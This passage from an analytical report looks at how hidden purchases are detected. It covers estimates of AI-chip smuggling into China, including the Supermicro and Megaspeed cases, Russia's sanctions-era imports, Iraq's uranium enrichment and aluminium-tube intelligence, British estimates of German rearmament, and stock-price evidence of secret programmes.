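Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has 10–80% with a median of 25%, and a footnote has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. If the distribution is lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. That is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's, so the stated medians suggest the model used 10–60%.

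The results suggest the opposite. Applying the middle of each discount described above reduces the 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 150,000. Dividing that by 28% gives roughly 540,000, close to the published median of 530,000, while dividing by 24.5% gives more than 610,000. This reconstruction is rough, so it is still unclear which range the model used. Both ranges start at 10%, so the choice would mainly affect the low end of the estimate.

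The table shows how the total changes with the detection rate. These are simple divisions, not results of the simulation.

| Detection rate | If Megaspeed diverted nothing (110,000 known) | Discounted allegations (150,000 known) | If every allegation is true (282,000 known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 440,000 | 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 180,000 | 250,000 | 470,000 |
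| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Clearing Megaspeed completely would lower the total by about a quarter, but detection rates of 10% and 80% differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI says the true figure almost certainly exceeds 300,000. This seems too confident, since Epoch's own interval starts at 290,000 and several combinations in the table are lower.

With so few large cases, the true detection rate could also change suddenly. If investigators had missed Supermicro, the known allegations would have been half as large, although the same number of chips would have reached China. The rate also covers only public cases, and officials may know of other schemes that prosecutors have not yet taken to court.

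### Two earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, used that figure as a starting point for 2025. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's comparison. The totals differ slightly from the sum of the two yearly medians because medians do not add exactly.

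| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025: chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI: chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025: H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI: H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The newer estimate is 23% higher for the number of chips but 47% higher for computing capacity, because it assumes that smugglers carried better chips. For example, it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then the latest. The Financial Times had found that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after model and widely available.

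All three estimates fall well within one another's intervals, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and the resale count above uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and for most of their sales. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports on purchases by institutions that American rules are meant to exclude. Records of purchases by final users could identify chips that never passed through an open dealer, though buyers who expect scrutiny are unlikely to leave many.

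### Supermicro

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. The customer on paper was an unidentified pass-through company in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Prosecutors say the company could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying, and that most of the servers went on to China. They give a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there.

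An order far too large for the buyer's premises is one of the easier warning signs for a supplier to check. But here the suspects worked with the supplier, and one had helped found it, so a licensing office that relied on the supplier to know its customer would have learned little.

The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the public heard of it, though it is unclear what prompted the hold. In December 2025 a Commerce officer went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and Sun helped put dummy servers in their place and lied to the officer. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice.

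The alleged trade had gone on for 26 months before the inspection and 29 months before the charges. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an inquiry led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, and that a trial involving the co-founder will be held in 2027. Sun's plea is good evidence that servers were diverted, but it does not establish that the full $2.5 billion worth reached China.

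### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 and rents out computing capacity from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia's staff inspected its sites, they counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's database lists the difference, about 50,000 chips, as an allegation.

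A missing chip may not have been smuggled, since it could be in a warehouse or on its way to a new site. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything in the right place. A month later it said it had visited more warehouses holding the missing hardware, without giving a number. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware.

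Nvidia's count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia compared its inventory with that count, it could have found every chip it expected and still missed 50,000. Import records were more complete because they covered purchases from all suppliers.

The American authorities had become suspicious much earlier. According to the official timeline in the Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, one of its executives. The Justice Department then took the lead.

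Yet Megaspeed imported another 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records. It is unclear who supplied them. A server maker can sell chips it already has without ordering more from Nvidia, so Nvidia alone may not be able to cut off a customer.

The company denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. The American government describes its visit as part of a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

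By then the case had become a political scandal. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 two congressional committees questioned him for 11 hours. The senior Democrat on one of them said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican account, says only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Neither account amounts to an admission about Megaspeed.

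### What counts as smuggling keeps changing

The amount of smuggling depends partly on what the law allows. Nvidia designed the less powerful H20 chip to comply with American export rules. By April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for the chip, China had legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted AI chips entered China over the next three months. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

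Legal sales of a chip should make smuggling that chip less attractive, but they don't reduce demand for better chips that are still banned. Smugglers had more customers during the H20 ban and newer chips to sell, so the higher total for 2025 does not prove that they had become better at avoiding detection.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Before November 2026, renting computing capacity in a foreign data centre generally didn't break American rules, so the estimate of 660,000 leaves it out. A new American rule covers some of this renting and took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule also requires export licences for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

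According to a Korean news report, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a foreign data centre needs an American licence for its chips if it rents Chinese companies computing power with a total processing performance of more than 12 million. This measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new country licences if they meet reporting requirements.

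Enforcing this will require data centres' contracts, payment records and computer logs. A customs record can show that a chip arrived in Malaysia, but not who is using it.

### Russia's imports through third countries

Trade totals showed much more about the electronics that reached Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments banned the sale of many goods with military uses, and direct exports fell at once. Exports of some of the same goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then rose sharply, and so did those countries' exports to Russia. The change was visible in monthly figures within months. Chupilkin and colleagues published a first version of *The Eurasian Roundabout*, their study of this trade, in early 2023.

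Three things made the diversion easy to see. It began on a known date, so researchers could compare trade figures from before and after. The neighbours had small economies, with no obvious need for so many more sanctioned goods. The sanctions lists identified goods by customs code, so analysts could check whether trade in banned goods was growing faster than trade in similar goods that remained legal.

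AI chips offer fewer of these advantages. Malaysia and Singapore have large data-centre industries, and a Malaysian company that imports a billion dollars' worth of servers may well be using them. The chips also become better and more expensive each year, so imports would have risen even without smuggling.

The Russian trade is still difficult to measure. Some of the extra exports to Kazakhstan were for Kazakh customers, perhaps including companies that had previously bought from a warehouse in Russia. Mirror statistics showed that other goods never reached the neighbouring country. The extra trade through the three countries was much smaller than the fall in direct exports, so adding it up would not give Russia's total supply. Russia also bought from China, Turkey and other countries that had not joined the sanctions.

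Prices complicate the calculation further, because the rise in unit values after 2022 suggests that Russian buyers were paying a premium. Suppose Russia spent $100 million on a type of component before the sanctions and the same amount afterwards, but at prices 50% higher. Judged by trade value, the sanctions would seem to have achieved nothing, although Russia was getting a third fewer components. A rise in unit values can also mean that buyers switched to better models, so it is only a rough measure of the premium.

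### Seeing a flow, measuring it and stopping it

Western governments quickly detected the trade through Russia's neighbours because it changed those countries' trade totals. The totals didn't identify the companies involved, though, and to stop a shipment governments needed both a company's name and the legal power to act against it. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had not adopted the Western sanctions, so an importer there could break a promise to its supplier not to re-export the goods to Russia without necessarily breaking local law.

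The American authorities had names early on in the AI chip trade, but they still do not know how many chips reached China. Even a perfect estimate of that number would not show what proportion of the attempted trade got past enforcement, because it would exclude failed attempts. The proportion would be 87% if officials had stopped another 100,000 H100-equivalents, but 52% if they had stopped 600,000.

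The resale price of smuggled chips is some evidence that enforcement has an effect. Epoch AI notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer sold chips that should have cost about $50 million for $103 million, although another had a smaller markup, selling chips normally priced at $180 million for $230 million. At 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, a fixed budget buys half to two thirds as many chips. Part of the premium may come from a worldwide shortage, which would have raised prices even without export controls.

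To stop Megaspeed's purchases, the Commerce Department would have had to tell its suppliers. It can do this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence before selling to a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily. After Jensen Huang's interview, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee ordered the department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter it had sent since January 2025.

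## When have purchases been missed or misread?

Investigators of chip smuggling mainly have to find out where AI servers went, because the servers have one obvious use. Most industrial goods have several, so an investigator who knows exactly who bought them may still be wrong about why. The best-known missed project and the best-known false alarm both involved Iraq. In the 1980s foreign governments failed to recognise its largest uranium enrichment project, and in 2001 American agencies wrongly took parts intended for artillery rockets as evidence of a new one.

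### The plant that nobody recognised

Davis and Kay, who were inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq's nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and may have been worth $5–10 billion. Yet in November 1990 American agencies had detected no coordinated weapons programme and expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, according to the presidential commission's *Case Study* of intelligence on Iraq.

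The main project used electromagnetic separation. A separator gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into circles. The lighter atoms turn more tightly, so after half a circle they land in a different place from the heavier ones. Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, give the distance between the two landing points as the radius of the circle times the difference in mass, divided by the average mass. For a radius of one metre, that is 100 × 3/238, or about 1.3 centimetres.

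The United States enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by electromagnetic separation. But each beam carries very little uranium, and workers have to keep stopping the machines to collect the product and clean the tanks. The American government began publishing the technical details in 1949, and by the mid-1950s people generally believed that no country would choose such a laborious method for weapons. Export-control lists left out the main equipment. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out that Iraq had avoided the hard work of getting round export controls by choosing the process that scientists had described most fully in print.

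Experts had also judged the method by its performance in the 1940s, but Iraq's engineers added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing, and designed the machines to run 55% of the time. Iraq also had plenty of cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that was often idle. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider the method a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Some experts still found the project hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it.

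Export controls may even have helped steer Iraq towards this method. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. A government that knows which goods others are watching can choose a technology that doesn't need them, if it is willing to accept a less efficient one.

At least one outsider suspected the project. Gsponer, a physicist, learned in 1979 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, that Iraq was interested in building an industrial plant of this kind, and tried to alert arms-control specialists with little success. Gsponer (2001) disputes the official view that nobody knew before the Gulf War. But a report of Iraqi interest in 1979 does not show that any government knew about the plant Iraq began to equip a decade later.

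### What Iraq bought and what it made

The production site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was to have 90 separators, whose magnets needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron. *EMIS Procurement* (2003), a reconstruction by the Institute for Science and International Security from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, reports that Iraq bought 3,600 tonnes from European companies and had made about 2,000 tonnes itself by 1991. It planned to make the rest in a foundry that a foreign contractor had built. If the plan had worked, closure for the iron (the share Iraq made itself) would have been 64% by weight.

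Iraq ordered the iron in rough shapes and machined them in Iraq, so the drawings did not reveal the final product. Iraq's state electrical company ordered six pieces from one European foundry. At about the same time, another European firm ordered 28 large pieces from the same foundry, and six of these had specifications identical to the Iraqi ones. The foundry therefore had evidence that the two customers were connected, but it would have needed a specialist to work out what the iron was for.

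Power supplies worried the Iraqis more, because Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 of an unusual high-voltage type that few companies made. Iraq bought about 40 in small orders from seven companies, took some apart and copied them. Most of the components still came from abroad, but they were cheap and easy to find. When a component was hard to get, the engineers substituted a simpler one.

One of these orders shows how little complete paperwork can reveal. In December 1988 an Iraqi government purchasing office agreed to buy six power supplies from Universal Voltronics, an American company, for about $1 million including training and spare parts. It paid by letter of credit through a New York bank and supplied an official letter saying the equipment was for radio-frequency heating and high-voltage tests. The company accepted this explanation because it fitted the general specifications, although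 five of the six units had the voltage stability that uranium separation requires.

Other purchases needed even less disguise. A Finnish company supplied about 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductors. The Iraqis feared that such a specialised order would make the company suspicious, but apparently it never did. Iraq bought graphite just below nuclear grade to avoid needing export permits. It could have made its own vacuum pumps but found that it could buy enough in Germany, Switzerland and Japan.

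A Yugoslav state company put up the buildings under a contract worth more than $100 million. The Iraqis told it that the site would make heavy military equipment, and kept its staff out of each group of buildings after handover. The Yugoslavs noticed that the Iraqi supervisor often had to consult someone else on technical questions. They concluded that another company, which they guessed was from Western Europe, was secretly supplying the technology, when the supervisor was in fact consulting the hidden customer.

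*Preventing Illegal Exports* describes how, after the war, the IAEA obtained Iraq's account of its purchases and compared it with records from suppliers, trade authorities and intelligence agencies. Much of the evidence therefore existed abroad. But the inspectors had Iraq's own explanations and knew which technology they were looking for.

### How it came to light

During the Gulf War, American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed it in heavy air raids without knowing what it was for.

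Inspectors who reached Tarmiya in May 1991 ruled out both of those explanations. They found 132 one-megawatt transformers beside the main building and a large substation on the site that fed them. The transformers could supply far more power than a centrifuge plant of this size would plausibly need. During the visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project, which made the rest much easier to work out. In June inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying away the magnets, and Iraq then declared the programme.

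By then 8 of the 70 first-stage separators had been running and had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of only 4%. The full plant might have made enough for one or two bombs a year, though nobody knows whether Iraq could have got it to work as designed.

Iraq's purchases for a separate centrifuge project, by contrast, made the project look larger than it was. They included enough iron cores for 10,000 centrifuge motors, far too many for the few machines Iraq handed over, so Davis and Kay feared that inspectors had missed a hidden plant. But Iraq, like Libya, had bought far more than it could use. It had built only four centrifuges by 1990, and investigators later concluded that the work had essentially ended in 1991.

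### Aluminium tubes: rotors or rockets?

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation. The agencies obtained samples when a shipment was seized in the Middle East. The Iraqi buyer's agent tried to get the tubes back by saying they were for race-car parts in Lebanon, according to a book passage in National Review.

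The lie was weak evidence of a centrifuge programme, because United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from buying such tubes for any purpose. A rocket factory would also have had to smuggle them.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, supported that view, saying the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought Iraq wanted the tubes for its 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy. The table gives both sides' main arguments, mostly from *Case Study*.

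| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Argument for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy, known as 7075-T6 | Strong enough for a rotor | Iraq had declared using it in the 81-millimetre rocket in 1996, and rocket makers in 14 countries had used it |
| Dimensions | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | The same as the Iraqi rocket's, including the wall thickness; too narrow and thick-walled for a good rotor |
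| Manufacturing tolerances | Seemed too strict for a rocket | Looser than for Iraq's earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers copying a design often ask for too much precision |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the strict tolerances |
| Output | Iraq would build what it could, even if it was inefficient | A bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 machines; Iraq's earlier prototype was four to five times as productive |
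| Other purchases | Iraq also wanted magnets, balancing machines and machine tools | These had other uses too, and the magnets were probably for missiles |

The Energy Department's specialists also looked for purchases that should have accompanied the tubes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* explains that a centrifuge plant of this size would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific components. There was no sign that Iraq was trying to buy them. Finding no orders is weaker evidence than finding one, because investigators may have missed them, but it would be surprising if they had detected the tube orders and missed all the others.

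### Why the wrong reading prevailed

All the agencies agreed that a centrifuge builder could use the tubes, and many analysts treated this as support for the nuclear theory. They should have asked how likely each kind of programme was to order these particular tubes, which exactly matched those in a known Iraqi rocket. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all rocket programmes like Iraq's would order tubes of this exact size and alloy, but only one in fifty centrifuge programmes would. An analyst who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then favour rockets by 25 to 1, and one who had favoured centrifuges by 5 to 1 should now favour rockets by 5 to 1.

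The facts needed for the comparison were easy to obtain. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions within the government in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they did not know them. Iraq had copied the rocket from the Italian Medusa. When a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* adds that the Energy Department's analysts, who had done the best technical work, were effectively shut out.

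Spin tests of the tubes deepened the disagreement. A CIA contractor reportedly spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, a rough indication that it might work as a rotor. Tests at higher speeds in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected to the method, and the contractor issued a correction that, in the agency's view, showed the tubes could survive 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department did not accept it. The tests could not settle what Iraq wanted the tubes for, because strong tubes would also have been a good fit for the rocket.

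Analysts also remembered their surprise in 1991 at the enormous programme Iraq had hidden from them, and in 2002 they feared a repeat. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story, and it attributed the lack of other evidence partly to Iraqi concealment. This reasoning is hard to disprove, because both Iraqi denials and a lack of evidence can be explained as deception.

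The Energy Department made a similar mistake. It was right about the tubes, but the magnets, the other equipment and reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Niger still led it to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The documents behind those reports were forgeries, as the IAEA saw as soon as it examined them. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

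In October 2002 the official American estimate nevertheless called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. The Washington Post (2003) reported the disagreement in January 2003. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq the previous autumn, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence for any other use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month.

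The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre rotor. It learned that Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, imported before 1990, which would have suited centrifuges better. It also found plausible reasons for the strict specifications. The rockets were inaccurate, the tubes had corroded in storage, and engineers under pressure from a demanding boss had tightened the tolerances, hoping this would help.

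The rocket programme's purchasing still looked odd in some ways. It had used less precise tubes before, and just before the war it was accepting lower-quality ones made in Iraq while still trying to buy the better ones abroad. The Survey Group put this down mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. A factory may order things for reasons that make little technical sense, so an analyst who assumes every specification has a good purpose can easily misjudge what the goods are for.

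### Britain's estimates of German rearmament

In the 1930s Britain tried to estimate how much of Germany's industry was working for war, which was harder than judging one purchase of tubes. This was the job of the Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small government office under Major Desmond Morton, who had worked for the secret service.

Britain had few better sources. *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (Wark, 1984) describes a secret service that could run few agents abroad and codebreakers who could read little German radio traffic. Most assessments came from a wider group of officials who combined secret reports with public information. The Centre supplied the economic part, and the army, navy and air force each studied their German counterparts.

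A materials balance uses production and trade figures to estimate how much of a material is available for military use. Suppose a country makes 60,000 tonnes of aluminium, imports 50,000 and exports 10,000, leaving 100,000 for use at home. If civilian factories need 70,000, the other 30,000 could go into warplanes. But a 10% error in the civilian figure would change the warplane estimate by 23%. And if the government had put 10,000 tonnes into a stockpile, the warplane estimate would be 50% too high.

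Germany was hard to study with this method because it had one of the world's largest engineering industries. It imported much of its iron ore and oil, which foreign customs records could show, but made its own steel, machine tools and engines. From 1936 it also expanded production of synthetic fuel and rubber to reduce imports. The government hid part of its arms spending by paying manufacturers with bills drawn on a dummy company called Mefo, which kept the debt out of the published budget.

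The Centre correctly saw that German factories were turning to arms on a large scale and that dependence on imported raw materials was a weakness. But by 1939 it tended to underestimate how much more Germany could produce, believing the economy was already near its limits. This encouraged hopes that a blockade would soon cripple the economy. After August 1939, however, the Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain that a naval blockade could not stop.

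British intelligence as a whole did worse. *The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark, 2010) describes how it first badly underestimated German rearmament, then wildly overestimated it, and on the eve of war decided largely on faith that Britain would win. It is hard to say how much of this was the Centre's fault. For most of the decade, the chiefs of staff gathered details from the Centre and the three services without trying to combine them into one picture. Policymakers such as Neville Chamberlain also used intelligence mainly to support what they already believed.

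Once war began, British planners complained that they lacked accurate figures even for Germany's aircraft output. Historians have since gained access to German archives, but they still disagree about how far Germany had mobilised for war. The historian Richard Overy mentioned these persistent disagreements decades later, when writing about a new history of the Nazi economy. The Centre's estimates of total mobilisation are therefore difficult to assess.

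### Would more data have helped?

More purchasing records would probably have helped most with Iraq's separators. Each supplier saw a modest order, but an office with all the orders could have counted 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for the whole programme, along with the copper conductors, high-voltage power supplies and vacuum pumps. Physics laboratories buy the same things for particle accelerators, so each item had an innocent explanation. The quantities were much harder to explain, because an accelerator that large would have been widely known. Davis and Kay leave open whether the purchases should have raised questions at the time.

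Someone would still have had to think of adding up the purchases. Analysts who expected centrifuges would have searched for special steel and rotor-making machines, and a larger database would have returned more of those. Listing what a builder would need for every method that could work, including the obsolete and inefficient ones, would address this problem, but a longer list also produces more false alarms.

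For goods with innocent uses, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Intercepting another hundred tubes would not have helped settle what they were for, but the Medusa's specifications might have settled it. Before looking at the data, an analyst can write down what each explanation predicts and which single fact would best distinguish between them. Doing so might not have persuaded people who dismissed contrary facts as deception, but it would have made their reasoning easier to challenge.

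Trade records reveal little when closure is high, because the inputs are made domestically. Iraq's foundry would eventually have supplied the iron without adding to foreign customs records, and Germany's machine-tool makers sold to German arms factories without appearing in them. Outsiders then have to rely on other evidence, such as power lines, satellite images and people who have worked inside. At Tarmiya, the transformers showed that the site used an unusual amount of electricity, but inspectors had to visit the site to understand what that meant.

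When a government publishes false statistics, its trading partners' figures can expose hidden imports but not hidden domestic production. Disbelieving everything the government publishes would mean rejecting accurate information too. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, but its 1996 declaration described the rocket accurately, and analysts could have matched the tubes to it in 2001 if they had taken it seriously.

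## Have markets and trade flows exposed secret buyers before?

Purchases that leave no customs record may still affect commodity prices. They can also affect share prices, because a secret customer makes its suppliers more profitable and some people know about the orders. In the 1950s an economist tried to use share prices to find out what was in the hydrogen bomb.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

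Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force. The economists there knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb, but their colleagues in physics would not say which metal it used as fuel. In later recollections quoted in *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014), Alchian said his candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked them up in a government yearbook, noted which companies produced them, and asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices.

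The shares of the Lithium Corporation of America stood out. In January 1954 Alchian circulated a memorandum at RAND called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days the head of RAND told him to withdraw it. Alchian had picked the right metal, since the bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March used lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen.

Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but newspapers at the time showed dealers bidding $3.50 at the lowest point, in mid-September, and $5.125 at the end of the year. The bid was $8.875 on the last trading day before the test and reached $13.125 only on 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Alchian probably merged the later rise with the smaller one he had studied. The memorandum is lost, so nobody can check which figures it contained.

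Newhard repeated the exercise with one producer of each metal, leaving out giants such as DuPont and Westinghouse because a single metal would hardly affect their profits. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 28.2% in March 1954, after the test, while the thorium producer's rose 19.6%. Over all of 1954, Lithium Corporation's shares rose 461%, compared with 61–64% for the other three companies. Most of this rise came after Alchian's memorandum, so it supports his choice of metal but doesn't show that he had enough evidence at the time.

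Struby's *Explosive returns* tested the months that Alchian actually studied. It used an event study, which estimates a share's normal return from an earlier period and adds up the differences between actual and normal returns. Using January to July 1953 as the normal period, Struby found that the shares gained just over 20% in a few months, and that the gain was statistically significant from mid-November into mid-December, apart from a brief dip.

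But the result depends on which period is treated as normal. If that period ends in June instead of July, the weekly result is no longer significant at the 5% level. After Struby allowed for market-wide price movements, only one week remained significant, although daily prices still showed a longer run. Adding the last nine months of 1954 to the normal period removed nearly all the significant results before the end of March, by which time the test had taken place.

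### Secret orders or a growing business?

Investors also had public reasons to buy the shares. In August 1953 Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, said it could not keep up with demand. On 30 November Lithium Corporation reported a profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of the year, up from $16,446 a year earlier. About two thirds of the lithium sold in 1954 went into greases and ceramics, so an investor could have expected the company to do well without considering demand from weapons programs.

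Struby points out that the unusual returns began before the November report. People at the company may have seen the results early and bought shares, using inside information about profits rather than weapons. But the two could overlap, because the published profits would have included income from any government orders the company was already receiving. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, had agreed in June 1951 to start producing lithium for possible use in a hydrogen bomb.

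The fuel was also only partly secret. In 1952 *Popular Science* suggested that people might come to call lithium "the H Bomb metal". On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport. Newhard is probably right that hardly anyone outside the programme knew which fuel each test would use or whether it would work, but an investor choosing between four metals did not need to know that much.

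Secret information may well have contributed to the rise, but the prices cannot show how much. This is also only one success, and a random pick among the four metals would have been right a quarter of the time. An analyst who used the same method and chose the wrong company would have had little reason to publish the result.

Lithium was an unusually favourable case. Lithium Corporation's total market value was less than $3 million at the end of 1953, so a few determined buyers could move its share price. The company was also small enough for one large customer to transform it, and its sales grew from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956. The same orders placed with DuPont would not have visibly moved DuPont's share price.

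### What happened to share prices before coups

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) provides stronger evidence that secrets can reach share prices, because it uses declassified documents to date the secret decisions. It covers 22 decisions to approve, fund or cancel operations against the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. These governments had taken over the property of foreign companies or, in Congo's case, threatened to. A coup would probably protect or restore that property, so news of a planned coup was valuable to anyone who could buy the companies' shares.

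Suppose an official tells a friend about an approved coup, and the friend expects it to raise a company's shares from $50 to $55. The friend starts buying at $50 from sellers who know nothing about the plan. As the buying continues, dealers raise their quotes, and other traders notice the demand and join in. The price moves towards $55 even though no newspaper has reported anything. This may take days, because a careful buyer spreads out the orders.

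The share prices followed this pattern. The average company had lost property worth about 18% of its market value, so its shares rose by only about 1.6% in the four days after the decision. A company that had lost all its assets would have gained an average of 4.4% on the day of the decision, 9.4% after four days and 13.4% after 16 days, but no such company was in the sample.

The study checked the result by moving the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days, which made the effect disappear. The effect remained when the study left out every day on which the *New York Times* mentioned both the country and its leader. Decisions to cancel an operation had the opposite effect, lowering the share price of a fully exposed company by 11.7% in four days.

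There was no effect for Cuba, perhaps because newspapers had reported so much about American plans that another approval was not news, or because traders expected the invasion to fail. The effect for Chile was small and not statistically significant. Dube and colleagues could not establish who had traded, but there were plenty of personal connections. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had once been on the board of United Fruit, the company with the most to gain in Guatemala.

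The method worked because the researchers already knew the dates of the decisions on Guatemala. United Fruit's shares gained about 2.4% in the four days after a typical decision. Their price normally varied by about 1.2% a day, or roughly 2.3% over four days. If the daily changes were independent and followed a bell curve, a gain that large would have occurred by chance in about one four-day period out of seven. Someone watching the price in 1954 without those dates would have had no reason to investigate.

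### Gold that central banks do not report

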